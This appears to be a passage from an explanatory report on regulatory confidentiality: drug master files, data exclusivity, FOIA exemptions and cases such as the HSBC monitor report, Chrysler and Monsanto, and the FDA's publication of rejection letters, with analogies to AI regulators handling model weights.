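5. Brook applies a year later with its own letter. The FDA considers the file again in connection with Brook's tablets. It never approves or rejects a master file as such, so Aster's success does not guarantee Brook's.

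6. Larkfield decides to change a solvent. It must notify both customers in writing, so that they can update their applications. If it stops supplying Brook, it can withdraw Brook's authorization.

Aster's letter lets the FDA use the file on Aster's behalf, but it gives Aster no more right to read the file than a member of the public has. Aster's application can therefore fail because of something Aster cannot see. *Letters of Authorization*, a set of FDA slides (Johnson, 2026), gives an invented example in which a supplier adds to its file a second factory that the FDA has never inspected. The FDA assumes that every customer uses every factory in the file, so it declines to approve a drug whose maker buys only from the first one. The supplier can fix this by amending the letter to name the factory that the customer uses.

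The letter also restricts the FDA, which already holds the file but reviews it only for customers the supplier has authorized. An AI regulator could likewise keep a model's weights sealed until the developer agreed to a particular test. Requiring permission works for drugs because a supplier that refuses it mainly hurts its own sales. But an AI regulator that suspected a model was dangerous would probably need to test it without the developer's permission.

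### Europe's two-part file

European regulators use a similar file but require the supplier to show the customer more. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018), the supplier divides its file into an Applicant's Part, which the customer receives, and a Restricted Part, which only the regulators see. In Europe, Larkfield would give Aster the ingredient's structure, a flow chart of the process, the quality tests and the data on how long the ingredient keeps. Larkfield could reserve the temperatures, reaction conditions and detailed validation results for the regulators. Aster would still have to keep the Applicant's Part confidential.

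The information is divided this way because Aster, the customer, is legally responsible for the finished medicine and must know enough to judge whether its tests of the ingredient would catch a bad batch. If Larkfield holds back too much, the regulator can tell it to move information into the part that Aster sees. Under the US procedure, the two companies settle between themselves how much the customer learns. Europe's version is better for a customer with little bargaining power, though the supplier gives up some secrecy.

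Europe does not allow the split file for biological substances, such as proteins made by living cells. A customer cannot establish the quality of such a substance by testing it without knowing a great deal about how the supplier made it, so a customer that saw only part of the file could not take responsibility for the medicine. A company that builds a product on another developer's AI model is in a similar position. It can test the model's answers, but it may miss behaviour it would have looked for if it had known how the model was trained.

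### Limiting use as well as disclosure

The approval of a generic drug shows why a company may need limits on both the disclosure of its information (who may see it) and its use (what someone who already has it may do with it).

Suppose a company called Calder has spent ten years and several hundred million dollars testing a new heart drug, and a rival called Dunmore wants to sell a copy. Dunmore must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as Calder's, and that the body absorbs the two in much the same way. It does not have to repeat the trials, because the FDA relies on its earlier finding that Calder's drug is safe and effective.

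Dunmore has not seen Calder's trial reports, and the FDA has not disclosed any part of them. Calder has still lost much of the commercial advantage it paid for. A stricter secrecy rule would not help, because the FDA already has the information and is only using it to make a second decision.

Data exclusivity bars the FDA from relying on Calder's trials to benefit Dunmore for a set time. The main US period lasts five years from approval and applies when the drug's active moiety, the part of the molecule responsible for its effect, is new to the FDA. During those years, the agency may not even accept an application that relies on Calder's trials without Calder's permission, although a rival that challenges one of Calder's patents can apply after four years.

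The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Active Ingredient* notes that deciding whether an ingredient is new can be technically complicated, partly because compounds can change into other compounds in the body. A lot of money can depend on that decision. Other parts of federal law set different periods for other products.

| What the FDA has approved | Period from approval | What the FDA may not do |
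|---|---|---|
| A drug with a new active moiety | 5 years, or 4 if the rival challenges a patent | Accept an application that relies on the first company's trials without permission |
| A change to a known drug that needed new clinical trials | 3 years | Approve the same change for a rival that relies on those trials without permission |
| A biological medicine | 12 years | Approve a close copy that relies on the original; it may accept the application after 4 years |
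| A drug for a rare disease | 7 years | Approve the same drug for the protected use, with some exceptions |

The rare-disease period gives stronger protection than the others because it can block even a rival that has run its own trials. It therefore limits competition rather than the use of data. Companies can also earn a six-month extension for studying a drug in children at the FDA's request, and the U.S. Code's *Extension of Exclusivity Period For New Qualified Infectious Disease Products* adds five years for certain drugs against serious infections.

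A rival that uses the patent exception can apply after four years but may wait longer for approval. If the FDA approved Calder's drug on 1 March 2027, Dunmore could challenge a patent and apply from 1 March 2031. If Calder then sued promptly, within the fifth year after its drug's approval, the FDA generally could not approve Dunmore's version until 1 September 2034, seven and a half years after it approved Calder's. A court could shorten the wait by ruling against the patent.

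Supporters of exclusivity argue that companies would run fewer trials if rivals could rely on the results immediately. Critics mainly object that it keeps prices high. Dunmore could avoid the five-year bar by running its own trials, but that would waste money and give some patients a placebo or an inferior treatment to answer a question Calder had already answered. In practice few rivals run their own trials, so limiting the regulator's use of data works much like a temporary monopoly. The advantage may also last beyond the formal period, because the FDA needs time to review generic applications once it can accept them.

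### What international trade law requires

The TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's 1995 treaty on intellectual property, also treats disclosure and use separately. Article 39.3 covers undisclosed test data that took considerable effort to produce and that a government requires before it will approve a drug or farm chemical containing a new chemical entity. The government must protect the data against "unfair commercial use". It must also keep the data secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

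The article gives no number of years and does not define unfair commercial use. The United States and the European Union have read it as requiring a period during which regulators do not rely on the data to approve a rival's product. Many developing countries and several legal scholars argue that a regulator is not engaged in commerce when it approves a generic, and that the article targets conduct such as stealing data or passing it to a competitor. The United States filed a complaint against Argentina partly over this question, but the two countries settled in 2002 without a ruling.

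The text better supports the second reading, since negotiators who wanted a fixed period could have written one, as they did for patents. Later trade agreements have done so, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which requires at least five years of protection for new drugs. An AI developer could not rely on Article 39.3 under either reading, because it covers only drugs and farm chemicals.

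### What rivals and regulators can still do

None of these rules stops a rival from discovering a company's secret independently. A competitor of Larkfield could develop an identical process in its own laboratory, or buy the ingredient and work out from its impurities how Larkfield probably made it. Trade-secret law generally allows both, though a patent could stop the competitor.

Data exclusivity is also designed to end. Once it and any relevant patents expire, the FDA can rely on Calder's trials to approve generics from any number of companies, and Calder receives no payment. The trial data usually become available on request at about the same time.

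Confidentiality rules cannot make a reviewer forget what they have read. A reviewer who has studied Larkfield's method of removing a toxic by-product will probably ask better questions when another supplier's file does not address that by-product. The reviewer is not allowed to reveal the method, but a well-aimed question can hint at it. Patients benefit from this learning, and it would be hard to ban without making reviewers worse at their jobs.

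Finally, data exclusivity restricts only the use of data to support a rival's application. It does not stop the FDA from using Calder's trials to investigate a side effect that appears in several similar drugs. An AI law modelled on data exclusivity might forbid a regulator to use one developer's weights to help another win approval, but without further limits, the government could still run the model for its own purposes.

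## What can the public or a court force a regulator to release?

An outsider who wants a company's information from its regulator can file a FOIA request without giving a reason, or seek the information as evidence in a lawsuit. A FOIA exemption does not by itself prevent disclosure in a lawsuit, so a shareholder's lawyer may be able to obtain an examination report that the regulator can withhold from a journalist.

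### One request, seven years

In July 2019 Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed journalist, asked the Department of Justice for a confidential report on the bank HSBC. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the history in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026). In 2012 HSBC accepted responsibility for weak controls against money laundering and for handling payments for customers under US sanctions. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if the bank reformed, and an independent monitor, Michael Cherkasky, checked its progress. His 2015 report ran to more than 1,000 pages and went to the Department, the Federal Reserve, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the bank itself.

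Judge John Gleeson, who oversaw the agreement with prosecutors, had already ruled in 2016 that the public could read an edited version of the report. That version left out employees' identities, most of the reports on individual countries, and details that criminals could exploit. An appeals court reversed him because it did not regard the report as a court record, though it noted that someone could still request it under FOIA. Leopold and BuzzFeed eventually asked only for Gleeson's edited version.

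The Department missed its deadline to answer, and they sued in October 2019. In a FOIA case, the government has to justify withholding a record, and the judge decides the question afresh. In January 2021, Judge Rudolph Contreras held that Exemption 8 applied to the report, but he told the Department to check line by line for anything the exemption did not cover. Its lawyers found nothing, and in September 2022 he let the Department withhold the whole report.

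### Why Exemption 8 covers so much

Exemption 8 covers anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions. Although Cherkasky was a private monitor and the Department of Justice does not supervise banks, Contreras found that everything in the report was either part of an examination report or related to one.

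Courts have read the exemption this broadly since *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Heimann* (1978), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many FOIA cases. Consumers Union, a non-profit group, learned that OCC examiners had found many New England banks breaking the rules on disclosing credit costs to borrowers, and it asked for the documents. It argued that Congress had written Exemption 8 in 1966 to prevent bank runs, and that examinations for compliance with consumer law did not exist then and revealed nothing about a bank's solvency.

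The court agreed that Congress mainly wanted to prevent bank runs, but it applied the statute's text as written, which covers every kind of examination report. It also found that Congress had a secondary purpose of keeping banks cooperating with their examiners.

Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright agreed with the result but thought his colleagues were too confident about what Congress had wanted. The committee reports and hearings offered little evidence, and it was mixed. Congress might have preferred a clear rule to one that made judges guess which report could start a bank run. Wright also doubted that examiners needed secrecy to get cooperation, because the OCC had a "considerable arsenal of weapons" for compelling it.

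The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) quotes a later D.C. Circuit decision that went further than the majority, describing Exemption 8 as "absolute protection" regardless of the circumstances in which the agency received or wrote the report. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995) called this an unusual level of protection for banks and their regulators. The only other exemption written for a particular industry covers geological information about wells.

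### The harm rule of 2016

In 2016 Congress made it harder for agencies to use almost every exemption. According to the statutory text in FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, an agency may now withhold an exempt record only if it "reasonably foresees" that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The agency must also consider releasing part of the record. The 2016 change does not apply to Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute specifically keeps secret.

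The government lost its victory in the HSBC case because of this rule. In *Leopold v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must release any separable part of a record that it can release without harm, even if Exemption 8 covers the whole record. The Department's sworn statements were too general to show that release would cause harm. It had to connect the harm to the particular information it was withholding and explain why Gleeson's edits were not enough. The Department also objected that an edited report would lack context, but the court said Exemption 8 does not protect against that.

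Contreras then read the edited report in private, and in January 2026 he ruled on each of the Department's concerns. He thought Gleeson had removed most of what would help criminals, and that a few more cuts would deal with the rest. The report criticised a piece of software, for example, but the edits hid its name. He also found no explanation of why findings from 2015 would still damage confidence in HSBC a decade later, after the government had asked to dismiss the charges.

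He gave more weight to candour. He reasoned that a bank facing prosecution was unlikely to refuse to cooperate with a monitor, but that its employees might be more guarded if their criticisms could become public. This justified withholding the monitor's findings where they drew on what employees had said, but not the routine passages about how the monitor had worked.

Contreras let the Department withhold those passages too, because of the foreign regulators' expectations. The FCA stated under penalty of perjury that it believed publication would be a crime under British law. It added that it might refuse to share confidential information with American regulators if it saw a risk that outsiders could get that information through the courts. Contreras concluded that releasing any part of the report, however trivial, would raise this concern among foreign regulators.

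Contreras's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 2024 ruling. The appeals court had asked for a link between the harm and specific information, but the harm he accepted would follow from releasing even the table of contents. Any agency that exchanges secrets with foreign counterparts could make a similar argument, which would restore much of the old "absolute" protection. The Department had also published summaries of the monitor's findings in 2014 and 2015, including the finding that senior managers had pushed back against internal auditors and got a more favourable report. In support of Contreras's decision, the FCA was describing how it might act, and a court has little basis for contradicting it.

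Leopold and BuzzFeed appealed again. *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit* (2026), filed by the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, urges the court to uphold the decision. The three lobby groups predict that even partial release would lead banks and examiners to avoid difficult conversations and written records. When they filed the brief in July 2026, seven years after the request, the Department had still not had to hand over a page. Litigation can take so long that few people still care about a record by the time an agency loses and has to release it.

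### Exemption 4 and business secrets

Drug companies rely mostly on Exemption 4. It covers trade secrets, and also privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from someone else. Once a court decides that information is a trade secret, it does not need to decide separately whether the information is confidential.

The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983) settled what a trade secret is for this purpose. In 1979 the group, a consumer organisation, asked the FDA for reports of complications from the artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The FDA refused, and at the time it defined a trade secret as any information used in a business that gave its owner an advantage over competitors.

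The court rejected this definition because it left nothing for the exemption's other category to cover. When asked, the government's lawyer could not give an example of commercial information that would not also be a trade secret. The definition also came from private disputes, such as those with departing employees, in which nobody had to consider the public's interest in government records. The court adopted the narrower definition that the FDA uses today, which requires a direct connection with production and therefore excludes reports of patients' complications.

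The manufacturers still won on most of the documents, because the court agreed that these contained confidential commercial information. It sent the dispute over the rest back to the trial judge. It also remarked that an agency cannot change what FOIA requires by promising a company confidentiality.

The court was applying a test for "confidential" that it had adopted in 1974 in the *National Parks* case. Information that a company had to submit was confidential if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The lens makers met the test by arguing that rivals would get the results of their expensive research for free. From 1992, the D.C. Circuit applied an easier test to information that companies gave voluntarily, asking only whether they normally kept it from the public.

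A request from a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, led to the end of the competitive-harm test. The newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from customers paying with food stamps. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because they did not think the harm to the shops would be substantial. The Supreme Court reversed them in 2019, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Six justices found no basis for the test in the ordinary meaning of "confidential". They held that information qualifies as confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

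A company must keep the information private, because nobody could call freely shared information confidential. The words "at least" leave open whether the company also needs an assurance from the government. The Court did not decide this, because the shops had one. A company that sends private data to a regulator without an assurance therefore cannot be sure whether a court would treat the data as confidential. Under Justice Department guidance from later in 2019, an assurance can be implied, for instance by the way an agency has handled similar records, but information generally loses protection if the agency had indicated that it would publish it.

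The decision gives a regulator's promise more weight than it had in 1983. A promise cannot make information confidential if the company shares it freely, but it can now help private information qualify. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, objected that FOIA is meant for examining dealings between government and business, and should not fail whenever both prefer secrecy. He would also have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. Agencies have been slow to update their rules. The OCC proposed deleting the competitive-harm standard in 2024 but did not finalise the change.

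### Harm returns through another door

The 2016 harm rule partly restores Breyer's condition, though it did not apply to the newspaper's request, which predated it. Trial judges at first disagreed about how the rule applied to business information. The Department of Justice's summary of *Seife v. FDA* (2020) describes a ruling that Exemption 4 protects the privacy of the information itself. On that view, every disclosure causes the relevant harm, so the 2016 rule adds no further limit on withholding.

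The Second Circuit took the other side in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Charles Seife, a journalist, had asked for documents about the FDA's accelerated approval of Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA released more than 45,000 pages, some with passages blacked out, according to Justia's case summary (2022). The court held that Exemption 4 protects the company's commercial or financial interests, so the agency must foresee harm to those interests to withhold information. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* notes that the harm no longer has to be substantial. Seife still lost, because the court accepted that publishing the blacked-out passages would cause such harm.

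Agencies may not have to show foreseeable harm, since the requirement doesn't apply when the law prohibits disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, and the D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Act covers at least as much information as Exemption 4. If courts accept the Act as a legal prohibition for this purpose, the harm rule will do little to help people who request business information.

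Judges can also ask whether the information is commercial at all. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), a federal appeals court ordered the release of reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces. Nothing in the record showed that these figures alone would reveal how the contractors produced anything or what they earned from it. Under this test, a company's staffing figures are more likely to be released than its formulas. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, supports two recent appeals decisions as a way to limit what it describes as the damage the Supreme Court did in 2019.

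Exemption 5 protects the regulator's deliberations. It covers documents passed within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain, such as a drug reviewer's memo recommending against approval. It generally does not cover a document that explains the agency's final decision. Since 2016, agencies have not been able to use the exemption's protection for internal deliberations to withhold records that are at least 25 years old. The OCC has proposed opening its supervisory files at the same age. A company's application is not an internal government document, so the company has to rely on Exemption 4 to protect it.

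### When a judge wants the evidence

Exemption 8 does not protect a bank's examination report from a court order, because the exemptions limit only what the public may request. If investors sue a bank for hiding bad loans and want its report, the OCC can instead claim the bank examination privilege. The D.C. Circuit accepted the candour argument for this privilege in *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992).

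The privilege covers examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. In the FDIC's sample report on the invented Bank of Anytown, the size of a borrower's loan is a fact and the overall rating of 3 is an opinion. Some statements mix the two, such as the finding that the bank has set aside about $325,000 too little, which depends on a judgement about which borrowers will repay. A judge may have to read the report privately to separate fact from opinion.

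A judge can order the release of opinions too if there is good cause. Under the 1992 decision, judges should consider how relevant the evidence is, whether the litigant can get it elsewhere, how serious the case is, what role the government has in it, and whether officials will become timid if such secrets can come out. Investors with a large fraud claim and no other proof of what the managers knew would have a fair chance of getting the report. Even after overriding the privilege, the judge could restrict the report to the lawyers and experts in the case.

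Bank regulators have tried to avoid this weighing of interests by forbidding banks to hand over documents. In 1994 Procter & Gamble sued Bankers Trust after losing more than $100 million on contracts tied to interest rates, and asked for documents the bank had exchanged with the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's rules required banks to refuse such demands. In *In re Bankers Trust* (1995), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had not empowered the agency to make a litigant disobey a federal court. The Federal Reserve could still claim the privilege, but the judge would decide whether the claim succeeded.

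This ruling binds only the federal courts in four states, and regulators' rules still generally require a bank that receives a subpoena to notify the agency and decline to comply. State courts have less power over federal agencies. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit held that a newspaper defending a libel case in Texas could not use a state-court subpoena to obtain OCC records. The newspaper had to apply to the OCC and, if the agency refused, challenge the refusal in federal court.

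Drug companies have no equivalent of the bank examination privilege. A patient who sues over a side effect usually seeks the documents from the company. A court can order the company to produce even trade secrets, typically on condition that the other side keeps them confidential.

### Old files and trial reports in Europe

The European Union's Court of Justice has paid more attention to the age of a record. *Baumeister* (C-15/16), decided in 2018, concerned records on Phoenix, a fraudulent German investment firm that became insolvent in 2005. Ewald Baumeister, an investor who had lost money in Phoenix, asked Germany's financial regulator for its files on the firm, including audit reports and internal memos. The regulator cited its duty of professional secrecy under EU law.

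The court held that information in a supervisory file is confidential only if it is not already public and its disclosure would probably harm the person who supplied it, a third party, or the working of the supervisory system. The regulator has to judge this when someone requests the file, even if the information was clearly confidential when the firm supplied it.

The court added that commercial information at least five years old is normally no longer secret, unless the company shows that the information is still an essential part of its own or someone else's commercial position. This presumption does not apply to information that is secret for other reasons, such as a regulator's supervisory methods. Contreras could therefore have reached much the same result on the HSBC report under the European test, because he relied on cooperation between regulators, not on the bank's commercial interests.

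*PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (C-175/18 P), decided in 2020, concerned another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A rival company had asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for a report on a clinical study of PTC's drug. The agency decided to release it after removing certain details, such as batch numbers. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential.

The Court of Justice disagreed. An EU agency may sometimes rely on a general presumption of secrecy, but it may choose to examine the document instead. A company that wants passages removed must identify them and explain how their release would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. PTC had not done so. It had to make the case for secrecy to an agency that was willing to publish, whereas in the United States the FDA itself had to justify withholding information about Sarepta's drug.

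### What a company can predict when it hands information over

Companies submit their information years before anyone asks for it, so they have to predict what an official or judge will later decide.

| Protection | What the company can expect at the start | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption 4, for a trade secret | A secret formula or manufacturing process will qualify | Whether it will still be secret when someone asks |
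| Exemption 4, for other business information | Private data given under a written assurance will usually qualify if it is commercial | Whether release would still cause harm, and whether the court will require harm |
| Exemption 8 | Almost any record of a bank's supervision will qualify | Whether the agency can release parts of it harmlessly |
| Bank examination privilege | The regulator can claim it for opinions | Whether the regulator will claim it, and how badly a future litigant needs the evidence |
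| EU secrecy for supervisory files | Commercially sensitive information is protected while it is recent | Whether it still matters commercially after five years |
| EU protection for clinical study reports | The company can object to the release of particular passages | Which objections the agency will accept |

A drug manufacturer can be most confident that its formula will stay secret, because it fits even the narrow definition of a trade secret and the Trade Secrets Act also forbids officials to disclose it without authority. A bank can be nearly as sure that Exemption 8 will cover its examination report, but less sure that every page will be withheld. The bank examination privilege is the hardest protection to predict, because it depends on how much a future litigant needs the documents.

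A company can improve its position by asking for a written assurance of confidentiality and keeping the information private everywhere else. Its protection also depends on the regulator wanting to keep the secret, because a FOIA exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not by itself require it to. In the food-stamp case, the newspaper argued that a win for the shops' trade association would only restore the government's freedom to choose whether to release the figures. The Supreme Court could still hear the case because the government had promised not to release them unless a court ordered it to.

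## Can the government later decide to publish what it received in confidence?

A FOIA exemption does not require an agency to keep a record secret. A company that wants to prevent publication therefore needs another law that forbids it, and enough notice to go to court before the release. The Supreme Court set out most of the rules in two cases, one about a carmaker's workforce and the other about pesticide tests. Since 2025 the FDA has raised the question again by publishing letters refusing to approve drugs.

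### What Chrysler could and could not stop

As a government contractor, Chrysler had to give federal officials information about its workforce and its plans for equal employment. In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency, which monitored Chrysler's compliance, told the company that outsiders had asked for records about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected, but the agency decided to release the records. It relied partly on Department of Labor rules that favoured releasing such records in the public interest, even if a FOIA exemption covered them. Chrysler sued on the day the release was due.

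Chrysler argued mainly that FOIA's exemptions oblige an agency to keep exempt records secret. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979; full text on Justia). FOIA creates a general duty to disclose, and the exemptions only mark where that duty ends. The Act lets judges order an agency to release records, but not to keep them secret. An exemption therefore protects a company only as long as the agency wants to use it.

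The Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a better argument, because it forbids disclosures that are not "authorized by law". The government replied that the Act was meant to stop leaks by individual employees and did not restrict formal agency decisions. The Court rejected that reading, under which the head of an agency could have made any disclosure lawful simply by approving it.

The Court then asked whether the Department of Labor's rules counted as legal authority. A regulation can authorize disclosure, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it and the agency followed the required procedure, which usually means publishing a draft and inviting comments. The Department's rules met neither condition. The laws behind them dealt with matters such as discrimination and government purchasing, and Congress was not thinking about releasing business secrets when it passed them. The Department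 had also issued the rules without first asking for comments.

Chrysler could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal statute. But the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets a company ask a court to set aside an unlawful decision, including a decision to release records in violation of the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call this a "reverse-FOIA" suit because the company sues to prevent disclosure. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the Trade Secrets Act covered Chrysler's records.

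These suits give companies substantial protection. Because the Trade Secrets Act overlaps with Exemption 4, an agency that may withhold a company's secret under that exemption usually must withhold it. Companies lose this protection if Congress authorizes the disclosure.

### Monsanto's three batches of data

Congress did authorize disclosure for pesticides. A manufacturer must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and submit test results to support the application. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on tests of its products' effects on health, safety and the environment. In 1978, Congress amended the pesticide law to let the EPA disclose much of this data to the public and use it to assess rivals' applications.

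Monsanto could not rely on the Trade Secrets Act, because a statute now authorized the disclosure. It turned instead to the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did. A company can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can exclude others from it, so publishing the data destroys that value even if the company can still use the data.

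Whether the EPA had taken this property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Congress had changed the pesticide law in 1972 and 1978, so the Court considered three periods separately.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided at the time | Could publishing the data, or using it for a rival, be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Secrecy for formulas, but nothing on the disclosure or use of safety data | No |
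| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No publication of trade secrets, and no use of them for a rival without Monsanto's consent | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as secret and did not receive adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, and a right to payment from rivals for some later uses; most safety data open to the public | No, if the EPA kept to these terms |

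The Trade Secrets Act was in force before 1972, but the Court held that it did not guarantee confidentiality. The Act punished only unauthorized disclosure, and the government might one day authorize disclosure of data about products that had long worried the public. The Court added that the Act offered even less assurance that the government would not use the data when considering a rival's application.

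This part of the decision is harsh on a company that felt protected by a criminal law against disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented from it. She objected that the majority had cited "some evidence" that officials were known to use one company's data for another's application, but had not decided whether the practice really was public knowledge (her opinion is reproduced by the O'Connor Institute).

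Monsanto knew the terms in advance for data it submitted after September 1978. The Court regarded the submission as a voluntary exchange for the right to sell pesticides, although a company that refused could not have sold them in the United States. The Court noted that Monsanto had kept submitting data under the new terms.

The years from 1972 to 1978 were the only period in which the statute explicitly promised both secrecy and exclusive use. Monsanto could reasonably have relied on that promise when it invested in its tests, so breaking it could amount to a taking.

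Even then, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using the data. A lower court had blocked the 1978 provisions, but the Supreme Court reversed because the Constitution does not require the government to pay before it takes property. Monsanto first had to seek payment from the rival that benefited, through arbitration if necessary. If that did not cover its loss, it could sue the government for compensation under the Tucker Act.

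Money can reasonably compensate a pesticide maker for losing its advantage over rivals. It would be a poor remedy for published model weights, because paying the developer would not help people whom a criminal harmed with the model. The developer might not be paid either, because the Senate's AI evaluation bill has no clause on trade secrets. A developer that handed over its weights under the bill could be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972.

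### The FDA starts publishing its refusals

The FDA sends a company a complete response letter to explain why it will not approve the company's drug in its present form. For many years the FDA generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so companies decided what to tell investors and patients about a refusal.

Companies' press releases often left out much of what the FDA's rejection letters said. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for refusing approval. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reports that seven letters noted higher death rates among treated patients, but only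 one of the matching press releases disclosed this.

An FDA task force suggested publishing the letters in 2010. Drug companies objected that they contained confidential business information, and the agency did not act on the suggestion. Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, also supported publication but decided against it. According to Morrison, Gottlieb said afterwards that the obstacle was the staff time needed to black out the secrets, not the industry's objections.

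On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Will Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Conceal* (2025) notes that they concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and that many were already in one of its databases. Publishing them was a small legal step, because the FDA's rules already open much of its correspondence with a company to the public once it approves the drug.

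In September 2025 the FDA went much further. It published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It said it would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leave in the companies' names. One letter was about Capricor Therapeutics' treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to Fierce Biotech, the company complained that the agency had not warned it and had misinterpreted its data.

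In April 2026 the FDA asked Congress for explicit power to publish information from the letters. Later that month the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the agency to act, on behalf of an unnamed drug company. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) explains that the petition mainly asked for companies to get a chance to object before publication, as they already do when someone requests their records under FOIA. It also argued that the releases were unlawful and should stop immediately.

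The FDA then stopped posting letters, and the government confirmed the pause only in July. Days later, on 10 July 2026, the agency posted more. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16. A government spokesperson then told Fierce Biotech that publication would continue and that the FDA had been improving how it reviewed and redacted the letters.

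The FDA also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would give the commissioner more discretion to publish the letters, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026). The rule would end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential. The FDA does not appear to have published the proposal yet.

The policy's future is now in doubt. In October the FDA restated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But on 12 November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the agency seemed to have stopped releasing letters again. Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the policy, left in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, is also about to leave, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a professional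 society for regulatory specialists. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have granted the power the FDA requested.

### Did the FDA break its own rules?

The petition's strongest argument concerns the FDA's rule against revealing that an unapproved application exists. Covington & Burling checked 127 published letters about unapproved applications and found at least 36 that revealed an application for the first time. If that count is right, the FDA broke a clear rule at least 36 times. The firm was working for a company that opposed the releases, but anyone can check its count against public records.

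The complaint about redaction is harder to judge. According to the petition, almost half the letters left in substantive descriptions of what was wrong with the application, and four included detailed clinical information that would help competitors. Dickos and Butler note that the petition does not specifically allege that the FDA published a trade secret. Patients and investors also want to read the reasons for a refusal more than anything else in the letter, so a letter without them would have little value.

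The petition also attacks how the FDA changed its policy. An agency that abandons a long-standing position normally has to acknowledge the change, explain it and consider the people who relied on the old one. The petition argues that the FDA did none of this properly. The agency's later steps suggest that it saw a legal problem. Amanda Conti, an analyst at the research firm AgencyIQ, says in *Expert* (Eglovitch, 2026) that the request to Congress may mean the FDA was worried that it lacked the authority to publish letters before approval.

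The FDA had good reasons to want to publish. A patient deciding whether to join a trial should be able to learn that a similar drug failed because it was unsafe. Publication can also help other developers avoid repeating a badly designed study. The petition calls this second benefit free-riding, because competitors learn from work the first company paid for. Both descriptions are fair, since the same sentence in a letter can spare patients a useless trial and also save a rival several months.

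Some companies seem comfortable with publication. When the FDA refused Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disease in February 2026, the company released the refusal letter itself. Its chief executive, John Quisel, told investors the company was "proud to be part of" the new standard, as BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reported.

Other companies may be growing more guarded. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told a conference in June 2026 that open discussion between companies and the FDA was already declining, and that companies worried more about what the minutes of their meetings would record. Bank regulators have long predicted that disclosure would have this effect. Temkin's account is some evidence that they are right, but it comes from one lawyer who thinks the policy is illegal.

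European practice suggests that a regulator can publish refusals without surprising applicants. The European Medicines Agency issues a question-and-answer document on the Friday after the meeting at which it recommends a refusal, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter. Fuller documents come after the European Commission's final decision.

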